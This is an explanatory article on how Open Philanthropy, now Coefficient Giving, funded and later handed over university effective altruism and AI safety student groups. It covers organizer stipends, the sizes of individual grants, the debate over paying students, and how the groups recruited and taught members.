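# Open Philanthropy's funding of university effective altruism and AI safety groups

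## What did Open Philanthropy fund on campuses, and who runs that funding now?

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid people from 2022 to 2025 to run student clubs on effective altruism and AI safety at more than a hundred universities. Two nonprofits it funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Kairos, now make those grants instead.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining that it was doing more work for donors other than Good Ventures. It said then that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

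Effective altruism is, in Coefficient Giving's rough definition, the idea that people should use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with whatever resources they have. It is also a movement with its own charities, conferences and career advice. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority and therefore worry about engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The field of AI safety addresses the risks from advanced AI through technical research on keeping powerful systems under control and through policy. People can care about AI safety without being interested in effective altruism, and this shaped a good deal of what Open Philanthropy did on campuses.

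Open Philanthropy's Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team, formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", made the student grants. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, the team described its work as finding and supporting people who might become useful partners, critics or grantees in reducing risks to billions of people. By then it had made more than 1,270 grants, worth over $440 million, to many kinds of organisations and individuals.

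The student groups are ordinary university clubs, where a few organizers run reading courses, talks, dinners and perhaps a weekend retreat. Most campus clubs do this with volunteers and very little money. Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding these groups were that people choose careers at university, that many people already doing work it valued credited a student group with leading them to it, and that groups varied a lot in quality, even among top universities. If the organizers caused that variation, money that attracted and kept better ones could be worth far more than it cost.

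### Before the fellowship

Some of the early money went to professors. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $250,000 for the work of Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Their plans for the money included student research and a speaker series, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Claire Zabel, who later made the public case for funding student groups, investigated the grant. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative received a much larger grant in January 2021, worth $1.5 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists student fellowships and career development among that grant's purposes, so the funding had already shifted somewhat from teaching towards recruiting.

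The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran its own scheme to pay student organizers at selected "focus universities", through the Campus Specialist programme and an internship version of it, until 2022. The head of its groups team explained the decision to stop in *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*. The team had tried to serve new university groups, advanced university groups and city groups all at once. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year. Weekly remote management calls, which organizers had seemed to want, helped less than hoped.

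In January 2022, CEA asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the support they had received on a scale of 1 to 7. CEA's own activities averaged 4.2, while support from others averaged 5.1. The comparison is rough because CEA had divided its own services into narrower categories, which may have lowered their scores. Still, the results were consistent with the team's other worry, that CEA was discouraging others from trying things by seeming to own the field. CEA called the withdrawal a tactical shift and said it was as excited about these groups as before.

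In August 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, was short of staff and stopped taking applications from most university groups. It thought Open Philanthropy could give these decisions more thought, but warned that making more of them in one place would make the same mistakes more likely to recur across grants. Groups probably also faced a stricter standard at Open Philanthropy, which had been accepting about 68% of university group applications, compared with just under 85% at the fund.

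### The University Organizer Fellowship

That same month, Zabel and a colleague, Asya Bergal, presented the replacement, the University Organizer Fellowship. They said it would pay part-time and full-time organizers at any college or university in the world, whereas CEA's scheme had been limited to its focus universities. It would also cover a wider range of subjects. Effective altruism groups remained eligible, including those concerned mainly with present-day problems, and groups on AI safety, existential risk, forecasting and rationality (the study and practice of clear thinking) were eligible too.

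Applicants could request money for their own time, for group expenses such as food and books, or both. Group leaders could also request money to pay helpers who worked under ten hours a week. Most grants went to people who organized for 15 hours a week or less. These were largely students, but fellows did not have to be. Open Philanthropy usually paid the stipend to the individual as a lump sum, and fellows did not become its employees or contractors. Fellows could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning material beyond the introductory level, such as machine learning papers if they ran an AI safety group. Applicants described their group, their planned role and their hours. Those who passed a first screen might then have to send written or video answers or do an interview. The team aimed to decide within six weeks and generally did not pay for work already done.

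Through the fellowship, Open Philanthropy offered no mentoring, retreats or other hands-on help. For these, it sent organizers to CEA's accelerator for new groups, to the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, or to EA Cambridge. Zabel worried in print that the team might give too little support and decide too slowly, and admitted to having no great answer beyond confidence in the team and in other organisations. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had funded groups at so many universities, from Harvard, Stanford and Oxford to Hanoi University of Science and Technology and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, that one small team could hardly have known them all well.

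### How the team judged organizers

Bergal mainly looked for organizers who were truth-seeking and open-minded, understood their group's subject well or at least knew the limits of their understanding, and cared about the group. They also needed enough social skill that people would not find them highly off-putting, which Bergal noted is a much lower bar than being friendly or outgoing. Bergal listed ambition, conscientiousness and good strategic judgement as nice to have.

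Bergal deliberately ranked ambition below truth-seeking, and suspected that others in the field felt less strongly about this. An energetic organizer with a weak grasp of the material reaches and misinforms more people than a lazy one, and may put off some of the people the group most needs. When a reader asked which of the two virtues Bergal would rather see more of in organizers, Bergal strongly preferred truth-seeking, because university effective altruism groups had already had a big push towards ambition. Bergal also advised groups to build a small core of members who have serious discussions, and to put less effort into recruiting.

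Bergal applied the rule less strictly when a group already had other strong organizers who wanted the applicant on board, when the applicant would handle logistics and not deal with students, or when the university was far from any centre of this work. At these distant universities, the ideas had spread less, a better organizer was unlikely to come along soon, and a weak one would do less harm to the wider community.

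By August 2022 the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly for the fellowship, or 60%. The EA Infrastructure Fund cited a slightly higher figure of 68% that month, though the two may count different things. By either figure, the process was moderately selective. Bergal acknowledged that the bar might be too high, because weak organizers might put off fewer good people than the team feared, in which case it should have funded more of them. She also acknowledged that the bar might already be too low and be damaging the trust the community relied on.

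### Zabel's case for groups on AI safety alone

Zabel doubted that effective altruism's kind of philosophical reasoning was the right way to bring people into work on the long-term future. Most people doing that work in 2022 had come to it that way and had spent years and a lot of money helping others do the same, so the approach naturally looked right to them. But Zabel thought that if they had never encountered effective altruism and someone gave them a convincing account of what AI might soon do, few would decide that the best way to find help was to teach students a moral philosophy first. Zabel considered the route "overly conjunctive" because newcomers have to accept several ideas in a row, and some people drop out at each step.

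The direct route requires less persuasion, because a large share of people already believe that human extinction would be terrible and that preventing it would be noble, as the plots of many films and novels suggest. Zabel also had a precedent in farm animal welfare and global health, which had long attracted valuable people who were not committed effective altruists. Organizers also tend to run better groups on subjects they know and like, and some of the best potential organizers would care about AI but not much about the rest of effective altruism.

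Paying organizers well also looks worse for an effective altruism club than for an AI safety club. People associate effective altruism with cost-effectiveness and the global poor, so the club has to justify the high pay. AI safety is associated with a highly paid industry, and a club focused on it doesn't imply that its budget is the best possible use of money.

Much of this was conjecture. Zabel had no results from AI safety groups to compare with those from effective altruism groups, because hardly any AI safety groups existed. Bergal saw this as a reason to fund them, since people learn the most from experiments that nobody has tried, and named the new Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) as a promising start.

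This argument is also in some tension with another of Zabel's worries, that more generous funding would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. A club that skips the philosophy is deliberately open to a wider range of people. Zabel replied that Open Philanthropy was funding work, "not feelings", so mercenary motives were acceptable in theory. But Zabel conceded that in practice shared goals go with better long-term results, and that the team had limited capacity to check what organizers were doing. The fellowship depended on good selection at the start to make up for limited supervision later.

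### The Century Fellowship

Open Philanthropy offered a few people much more support through the Century Fellowship, which it launched alongside the organizer programme. The fellowship funded people early in their careers for two years, starting at $100,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* also lists $10,000 a year for personal development, help with health insurance in the United States, and seed money for new ventures with up to five full-time collaborators. Fellows who supported student groups were automatically offered another $100,000 a year for group expenses. Undergraduates could not usually hold the fellowship while still studying. Ambition was one of the four selection criteria, though it was only a secondary quality for ordinary organizers.

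The first cohort of Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship cost about $1.89 million over two years. *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* names eight people, three of whom had led student groups: Kuhan Jeyapragasan at Stanford, Julia Karbing at Oxford and Olivia Jimenez at Columbia. Karbing used the fellowship to start the AI Safety Hub. Open Philanthropy permanently closed applications in September 2023. Its team had concluded that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, made more sense in almost every case, so there was little reason to spend staff time on a separate programme.

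### The handovers of 2024 and 2025

The organizer programme lasted longer, but it too came to look like a poor use of the team's time. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that effective altruism groups could apply to the fellowship only until 31 December 2024. After that, they would go back to CEA, which had funded them before 2022.

Eli Rose, a programme officer on the Capacity Building team, gave two main reasons for handing over the programme. First, the team was now making grants in more areas and wanted to pass its small-grant programmes to others, which also suited Good Ventures' preference for fewer strategies that take less effort to run. Second, student groups take a lot of effort to fund well, and CEA knew things about the organizers that Open Philanthropy did not, because it already mentored them and met them at retreats.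 This split between money and mentoring had been part of the design in 2022. Rose called Open Philanthropy an "okay home" for the programme but not an excellent one.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had already taken over funding for the two full-time effective altruism organizers that summer. It now expected to make more grants for group expenses, with detailed guidelines for spending instead of the flexible sums Open Philanthropy had given. It did not take over pay for part-time organizers. Open Philanthropy was in any case ending stipends for undergraduates at every kind of group, largely because of how such payments looked on campus.

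Open Philanthropy kept supporting AI safety groups for another seven months because there was no one else to take them on. On 22 July 2025 it closed the whole programme and passed most of the groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring new people into AI safety. Open Philanthropy cited Kairos's strong team and its record with student organizers, who Open Philanthropy believed had benefited from more active support than a foundation could give.

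Rose wrote on the funder's behalf that "neither of these changes reflect any change in our thinking" about the groups' value, and the funder made the same point in its 2025 announcement. A departing funder has an incentive to say this, and CEA said much the same when it withdrew in 2022. But Coefficient Giving's actions since then make the assurance believable in the case of AI safety groups.

The fellowship had also been open to clubs on forecasting and biosecurity, but Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directs only effective altruism and AI safety groups to a successor. Organisations with full-time staff that run programmes for students can still apply to Coefficient Giving directly.

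### How the two successors pay groups

Kairos runs its support through Pathfinder, a programme that combines the old fellowship's funding with mentoring. Under the rules Kairos set out in July 2025, each group starts with $500. The organizers then draft a budget with a mentor, usually someone who has run such a group, and Kairos funds the group based on that budget. Some graduate students can also receive a stipend for their time. Kairos promised entry standards and funding levels close to the old fellowship's.

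Because most student clubs are not legal entities, Open Philanthropy had sent money to individuals' bank accounts and left them to sort out the tax. Pathfinder instead uses a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an established charity that holds money for projects that are not legal entities. Organizers spend the money using a card with a spending limit. Experienced organizers who don't want a mentor can apply at any time to Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants* and should hear back within a month. The programme was still running in autumn 2026. In *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, Kairos set a deadline of 28 July and a kickoff on 7 August, and asked each organizer to apply individually.

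The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paused payments to groups in June and July 2025 while Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled its grants, shut down its grantmaking systems. Payments resumed on 11 August. In 2026, CEA's *Group Support Grants* cover running expenses and specific projects but do not pay for anyone's time. AI safety groups cannot apply, although an effective altruism group may use a grant to run an AI safety course. There is no fixed limit, and default amounts start at $400 to $1,500 a year. In January 2025, CEA said the usual range was $2,000 to $8,000, though the two ranges may not refer to groups of the same size. CEA offers mentoring separately through its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, which begins with three one-hour calls and pays no stipend.

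The growth is in AI safety groups. Kairos reported in 2026 that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Some of that increase must come from Pathfinder absorbing the groups that Open Philanthropy used to fund, but the number of groups seems to have risen as well. In autumn 2025, Kairos put its network at nearly 100 groups, up from a few dozen a year earlier.

Coefficient Giving then committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, which Kairos called one of the funder's largest commitments to building up the AI safety field. The money is for all of Kairos's work, including SPAR, a research mentoring programme that expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round. It also covers a residency for non-researchers, a workshop series, a planned incubator for new organisations and a shared database of job candidates. Kairos has not published a figure for student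 groups alone.

Kairos does plan to spend more on the groups. Until 2026, Pathfinder offered them little beyond money and a mentor, and Kairos still had only three staff in January. It now has 12 and is hiring a head of groups. It plans for that person's team to pay regional organizers who each serve several groups, start new groups at top universities, and support more student-run events. One commenter on Kairos's announcement warned that it was taking on many new directions at once and probably overestimated how clearly it could tell success from failure in each.

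## How much money did groups and their organizers receive?

A typical student group had a budget of several thousand dollars a year for food, books and a retreat, and Open Philanthropy often also paid one or more of its organizers part-time. A few groups received far more. The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT together received about $2.9 million, nearly half of what the University Organizer Fellowship paid out at more than a hundred universities up to April 2024.

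### Grants to particular universities

Most of the large grants went to organisations that supported the students rather than directly to the clubs. At Harvard and MIT, the main recipient was the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that hosts AI safety programmes. It received money for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST), first called HAIST, and for MIT AI Alignment (MAIA).

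The amounts below are Open Philanthropy's own figures. Some of the dates come from Longterm Wiki, a database that copies Open Philanthropy's grant records, in entries such as *Centre for Effective Altruism*. A dash marks an undated grant.

| University | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | CEA | Aug 2022 | $250,000 | Temporary office for HAIST, one year | Open Philanthropy |
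| Harvard | CBAI | After Feb 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard | CBAI | Nov 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for students | Good Ventures |
| MIT | CBAI | – | $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| MIT | CBAI | Dec 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| Harvard and MIT | CBAI | Oct 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs for AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
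| Harvard and MIT | CBAI | Mar 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including support for both groups | Longterm Wiki |
| Harvard | Fiona Pollack | – | $75,000 | Organizing effective altruism at Harvard | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Stanford University | Dec 2019 | $250,000 | Student education on catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Jan 2021 | $1,500,000 | Education on catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy |
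| Stanford | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | – | $630,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Associated Students of Stanford University | – | $10,000 | Law school effective altruism group, two years | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge (UK) | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | – | £164,884 (about $209,765) | Events, programmes, retreats and salaries | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge (UK) | Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | Dec 2023 | $50,006 | Student group expenses | Good Ventures |

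The grants in the first six rows were for HAIST/AISST and MAIA alone and total $2,877,899. Of that, $951,678 was for the Harvard group, $756,221 for the MIT group, and the rest for the two together. Including the March 2023 grant brings the total to $3,265,640, but that grant also paid for CBAI's other outreach.

CBAI received several smaller grants that benefited students less directly. Open Philanthropy gave it $284,629 for machine learning bootcamps and a student research programme at Harvard and MIT. It also gave $66,950 for a workshop for people who run AI groups and $78,000 for a later one, listed as *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Research and Governance Workshop 2024*. In May 2025 it gave another $140,000 for a conference on artificial general intelligence that AISST members ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki.

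Excluding the 2025 conference, the grants to CBAI listed here total about $3.45 million. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on American tax filings, puts all recorded grants to CBAI in 2023 and 2024 at $3.5 million. The filings and the grant records may assign some payments to different years, but the similar totals suggest that few large grants are missing and that CBAI depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. The largest payer in the filings is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, at $2.4 million, so Open Philanthropy probably sent much of its money for CBAI through that foundation.

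Stanford's total of about $2.4 million is not comparable with the Harvard and MIT figures, because nearly all of it supported work that two professors led, and only part of that work was a student group. The law school's $10,000 over two years is much closer to an ordinary club's budget. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub isn't purely a student club either, since it includes professionals and pays staff.

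Through the fellowship, Open Philanthropy supported organizers at Oxford and at five London institutions: Imperial College, King's College, University College London, the London School of Economics and Northeastern University London. It did not break the fellowship's total down by university, so the amounts for Oxford and London are harder to determine.

### Amounts that are easy to get wrong

Good Ventures lists one grant to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative as $50,006 in the amount field but £24,551, or about $31,263, in the description. The gap of nearly $19,000 is too large to be due to exchange rates. Good Ventures updated the amount field in September 2025, so the larger number is probably the current one. Dollar totals that include British grants are approximate anyway, because they depend on the day of conversion.

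Counting grants for shared offices as student group funding causes much bigger errors. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy gave CEA $8,875,000 for a five-year lease and refurbishment of an office in Harvard Square, where around 50 people from effective altruism organisations and related projects would work. In April 2023, it gave the same organisation, by then called Effective Ventures, another $7,644,020 for a five-year lease and refurbishment in Harvard Square. Neither grant was for a student group, and each is larger than the fellowship's total to April 2024.

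The total cost could be anywhere from $7.6 million to $16.5 million, the sum of the two grants. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the second grant "follows" the first, so it may have replaced some or all of it. This is quite possible because the purpose and the number of desks are the same. The second grant also has two entries in the grants database, *Centre for Effective Altruism Harvard Square Coworking Space 2023* and *Effective Ventures Foundation USA*, so adding up the entries could count it twice.

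Open Philanthropy's smaller grants for office space in Oxford also don't belong in a total for Oxford's student groups. It made two grants totalling $776,271 to the University of Oxford and CEA for an office that CEA would share with three research organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2024* records another $500,000 for an Oxford office.

### What an ordinary group received

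Open Philanthropy reported that the fellowship's grants totaled $5,873,322 from 2022 to April 2024, and listed 122 places where it had supported groups. Six of these are obvious repeats under slightly different names. Excluding them, the average is about $50,600 per place over roughly two years.

Almost no group's funding was close to that average, because pay for organizers' time could be many times larger than a club's running costs. An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, shared one American organizer's budget as a good example of a typical one. It totaled about $7,500, made up of about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services such as Zoom, and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

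Pay depended on hours, country and whether the organizer was an undergraduate. These were the usual American terms, first in Open Philanthropy's early description of the fellowship, then in its later one, and finally in its 2025 rules:

| Terms | Undergraduates | Other part-time organizers | Group expenses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $45,000–80,000 a year if full-time (about $22–38 an hour) | $60,000–95,000 a year if full-time (about $29–46 an hour) | $2,000–40,000 |
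| Later | $21–27 an hour | $25–32 an hour | $2,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | None | $25–32 an hour, graduate students only | $2,000–10,000 |

The hourly equivalents for the early terms assume a 40-hour week all year. On that assumption, the bottom of the undergraduate range barely changed from the early terms to the later ones, while the top fell by almost a third. British undergraduates received £15 to £19 an hour under the later terms.

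At the later rates, an American undergraduate who worked 15 hours a week, the upper end for most fellows, would have received between $9,450 and $12,150 over a 30-week academic year. A group with one such organizer and the typical budget would have cost about $17,000 to $20,000 a year. The usual starting pay for full-time organizers was $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or $66,000 to $84,000 a year, plus $10,000 for health insurance and up to 25% more if the work needed technical expertise.

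The $50,600 figure falls between what a cheap kind of group cost and what an expensive kind cost. It also combines New York with countries where organizers were paid less because the cost of living was much lower, and a single university could have several groups or several paid organizers. MIT isn't on the list, apparently because its group, MAIA, which was one of the best-funded anywhere, got its money through CBAI.

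Groups could also get some funding outside these budgets. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $75,617 to reimburse student organizers who bought copies of *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism, for reading groups and events. Longterm Wiki lists a separate reimbursement grant in Britain.

### The Washington Post's figures

Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post in July 2023 that the fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and that a group could get $100,000 a year for expenses. Tiku also wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. The article also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

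The $80,000 was the top of the range for full-time work. Replying to the forum post about the article, Open Philanthropy said that it prorated the pay, and that only someone like a student taking a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city might get that much. At the same top rate, a student working 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would have received about $17,000, which is still a lot for running a college club. The health insurance figure looks like a mistake, since Open Philanthropy's terms gave $14,050 and limited it to full-time fellows.

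Open Philanthropy did not deny the $100,000 figure for expenses, but said nearly all groups had much lower budgets. It offered the same amount to Century Fellows who supported student groups, though that fellowship was far more selective. Tiku may have combined the two programmes, although Open Philanthropy did not say so.

Open Philanthropy accepted the article's figure of half a billion dollars as a fair description of its total AI spending over eight years, provided its work on effective altruism and existential risk is counted as partly about AI. Under 5% of that, or less than $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, which is consistent with the grants above. The total also included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research funding, so it is a poor measure of what students received.

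### Whether to pay students at all

In 2022, Open Philanthropy thought higher pay for organizers could be good value. In Bergal and Zabel's explanation of the fellowship, Zabel considered raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour. Zabel was fairly confident that the raise would be worth it, other risks aside, if it made a group even 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling. A middling group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

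For a student working 450 hours a year, the raise would cost $6,750. If it increased the chance of a much better group by 5 percentage points, each much better group would cost an average of $135,000 a year. Open Philanthropy thought this was a good price because it very highly valued the careers of the people such groups produced. The estimate depends on the 5-point increase, but Zabel had no measurement of it. Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. By the later terms, undergraduates were getting $21 to $27 an hour, much closer to the lower-pay option.

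Bergal urged anyone organizing for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, even if they would have done the same activities for free. Bergal thought that paid people generally do better work, and that pay shows other students they needn't make huge sacrifices to organize. So some of the money went to people who would have organized anyway, and paying them could help only through extra hours, better work or the example they set.

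Zabel also knew the pay might look frivolous. The team's general policy was to explain its unusual choices and not to avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure". Two years later, Open Philanthropy gave considerable weight to this kind of disapproval.

When Rose announced the end of undergraduate stipends in December 2024, he cited surveys of the organizers Open Philanthropy had funded. On average, organizers reported that stipends had substantively increased their motivation, hours and perceived effectiveness, though the effect was "not enormous". Some could not have organized without the money. But organizers also reported that other students often viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, and some organizers were reluctant to mention them. Undergraduates running groups in other fields rarely got paid.

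The evidence on both sides is weaker than it seems, because people who receive money have a reason to report that it helps, and Rose published no figures for either the gain in hours or the damage to a group's reputation. Rose called the decision difficult and not obvious. He reasoned that organizers already have to defend unusual ideas, and it would be better if they didn't have to defend their pay as well. Open Philanthropy kept paying for food and retreats, where it thought the balance of benefits and drawbacks was better. It also kept stipends for graduate students, whose time it considered more valuable on average and whose pay would surprise fewer people.

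Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement (2024). Habryka argued that if paying organizers does more good per dollar, stopping in order to look frugal wastes money. Habryka also thought the change would be harder for organizers to defend than their pay had been, which they could explain as cost-effective. They would now have to explain that their club teaches people to follow cost-effectiveness even when the results seem weird, but that its funder had made an exception because people found this result weird. Habryka expected that compromising on principles to manage a reputation would lose more respect in the long run.

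One commenter called this circular. The commenter argued that Open Philanthropy had counted the reputational effects and concluded that the change did more good overall, so it wasn't compromising by its own standards. If it had overestimated those effects, the commenter saw that as an ordinary mistake. Habryka answered that the same defence could justify telling people whatever produces the best behaviour. He also thought it was a bad start to treat students as too ignorant to understand the principle the club exists to teach.

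Another commenter questioned whether paid organizers were more cost-effective than volunteers. The commenter argued that paid students might do more, but not enough to justify the cost, and that an organizer's main job, attracting people to altruistic work, is harder if other students think the organizer is in it for the money. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy staff had historically rated university groups well above most other grants, but acknowledged that he was inferring what they thought of stipends in particular.

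This last objection to Habryka seems right. For most grants, public image is secondary, but a student group exists largely to make a good impression on strangers. If stipends put them off, the funder gets less of what it wanted. Habryka's worry about honesty also has less force here because Open Philanthropy published its real reason. But it did not publish any estimate of how many students the stipends had put off, so outsiders can't tell whether it struck the right balance.

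One commenter proposed keeping stipends for organizers who can't afford to volunteer, at rates no higher than other student jobs at the same university. Eligibility for need-based financial aid could serve as an imperfect test of need. Otherwise, the commenter argued, students with family money would get a head start in a competitive job market by doing unpaid work that others had to turn down.

Weronika, an organizer who commented on the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2024 post about the change, said a part-time grant had been the most important thing in starting her group. She was its only organizer and could not see how to combine running it with studies and a job. Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty. A third said that was too strict a test, because ordinary students work too. In a 2024 survey of 10,000 students in Britain, 56% of full-time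 undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. That is about as much time as many fellows spent on their groups, so a student with a typical job would struggle to do both.

The same commenter noted that students often serve on club committees without pay, but usually for only two to five hours a week and with others to share the work. A small club can probably manage on that, but a group that depends on one person for 15 hours a week is much more vulnerable to the loss of a stipend. CEA's Joris Pijpers agreed that the stipend probably determined whether some people organized at all, and said the important question was how many. CEA promised to look into it, but its 2026 grants still don't pay for anyone's time.

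## How did the groups recruit and teach students?

Most of the groups took students through the same steps. At the start of term, organizers advertised through mailing lists, posters, club fairs and short announcements in lectures. Anyone could apply for an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and small-group discussion, usually with free food. During or after the course, organizers met the keenest participants individually to discuss their doubts and career plans. Some of these students then went on a weekend retreat with people who already worked in the field. After that, students could move on to mentored research projects, programming bootcamps, jobs, or helping to run the next course.

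Organizers often call this a funnel, because fewer students remain at each step. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, a student group that publishes unusually detailed figures, received 244 applications for its introductory courses in autumn 2025 and accepted about 80. Its organizers thought one-to-one conversations were probably the step groups neglected most. In their experience, reading blogs and listening to speakers isn't enough to make someone give up the career they would otherwise have chosen, and a conversation lets an organizer find out what that person thinks.

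### Effective altruism groups and CEA's pilot

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Dave Banerjee describes taking this route. Intrigued by a rumour that Columbia's effective altruism club was a cult, Banerjee took its introductory fellowship as a freshman. Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to a conference in San Francisco, had about thirty one-to-one meetings, and went straight on to a retreat for people building longtermist groups. Banerjee came home convinced that AI safety mattered most and became the club's president shortly afterwards, while still fairly new to the ideas the club was teaching.

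By Banerjee's outline, which he admitted was exaggerated, the course began with how much good one person can do, then covered charities and animals before turning to existential risk, longtermism and AI. In the last two weeks, participants discussed their own views and heard about conferences and retreats. The order of topics matters for his later criticism.

Organizers with other commitments can still run a large course like this. *Building a Campus EA Group in No Time*, by a Princeton graduate student who works part-time at Coefficient Giving, describes a revived club with 150 students in its eight-week summer programme.

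In July 2024, CEA began a pilot at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. The pilot kept the usual sequence but gave organizers much more help. Mentoring started in July instead of late August so organizers could plan before students arrived. CEA also held a planning retreat in August and scheduled a November workshop on what to offer students after the introductory fellowship, when many stop participating.

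CEA also set targets for each group to reach by the 2026–27 academic year: at least 50 people completing an introductory fellowship, 15 to 20 attending conferences, and eight or more becoming highly engaged and taking significant action. In autumn 2024, almost all the pilot groups had at least 20 sign-ups. Most had more than the year before, but 20 sign-ups is far fewer than 50 completions. The other early results were about organizers' motivation, which rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10 at the August retreat.

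The pilot groups were supposed to be "principles-first", meaning that they would teach a way of comparing problems without favoring any one. CEA thought this was still valuable now that clubs for particular causes were flourishing at many universities. Joris Pijpers, who ran the team, acknowledged that most of the talented people CEA wanted to reach were not at a few famous institutions. He estimated that the pilot had taken about 20% of the team's time since May, compared with at least 30% for support open to groups everywhere.

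### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

Before HAIST started in spring 2022, organizers at Harvard spent a semester handing out books on existential risk and running reading groups and weekly dinners. They then emailed people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all joined. Members had to be considering a career in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. About 15 students met over dinner each week for two hours and spent roughly half that time reading in silence.

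That autumn HAIST and MAIA expanded together. Over 230 people applied for their introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled, in 13 groups that met weekly. About 60 were still attending when the organizers reported on the term. The organizers also matched 20 students with research mentors and held two retreats for 85 people in all, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy.

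Keeping 46% of participants sounds poor, but Georgia Tech's technical course did about the same three years later:

| Course | Applications | Started | Still attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, introductory, autumn 2022 | Over 230 | About 130 | About 60 (46%) |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, autumn 2022 | – | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 238 | About 126 | About 50% |
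| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 121 | About 43 | About 85% |

Policy courses seem to retain students better, but the numbers are small, and Georgia Tech was more selective with its policy applicants in the autumn, accepting fewer than a quarter of them.

The Harvard and MIT organizers wanted to attract people with a range of motives, so they presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, while also describing it as extremely important. They advertised on the course sites and mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends directly. This was an efficient way to find people with the right skills, but it favoured students who were already in those classes or social circles.

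All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organizers had recruited most of the leaders over the summer. They based the course on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum by the OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, and extended it from seven weekly meetings of an hour and a half to ten of two hours. The extra time let participants do the reading during meetings. They understood the texts better when they weren't rushing to finish beforehand, and the organizers saw no sign that longer meetings tired participants. If a reading went poorly in the groups that met early in the week, the organizers replaced it before the later groups met.

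Georgia Tech's experience supports having participants read during meetings. Organizers there assigned reading in advance, found that many participants stopped doing it, and in 2026 were considering moving it back into meetings.

HAIST also had an office, which the organizers thought led to many more conversations between members and newcomers. MAIA had no office that term and met in classrooms scattered around MIT, and its dropout rate was significantly higher. The organizers suspected that the causes included the lack of an office, a later start, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and a particular dislike of reading groups at MIT. They couldn't tell which of these mattered because all were present at once.

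Their other main regret was spending so much of the term on beginners. They had planned to do more to teach machine learning skills and support research, but so many strong candidates applied that they spent more time on introductory teaching. MAIA held no advanced meetings for its existing members until late in the term. The research programme did not start until late October, so most of its students did little research.

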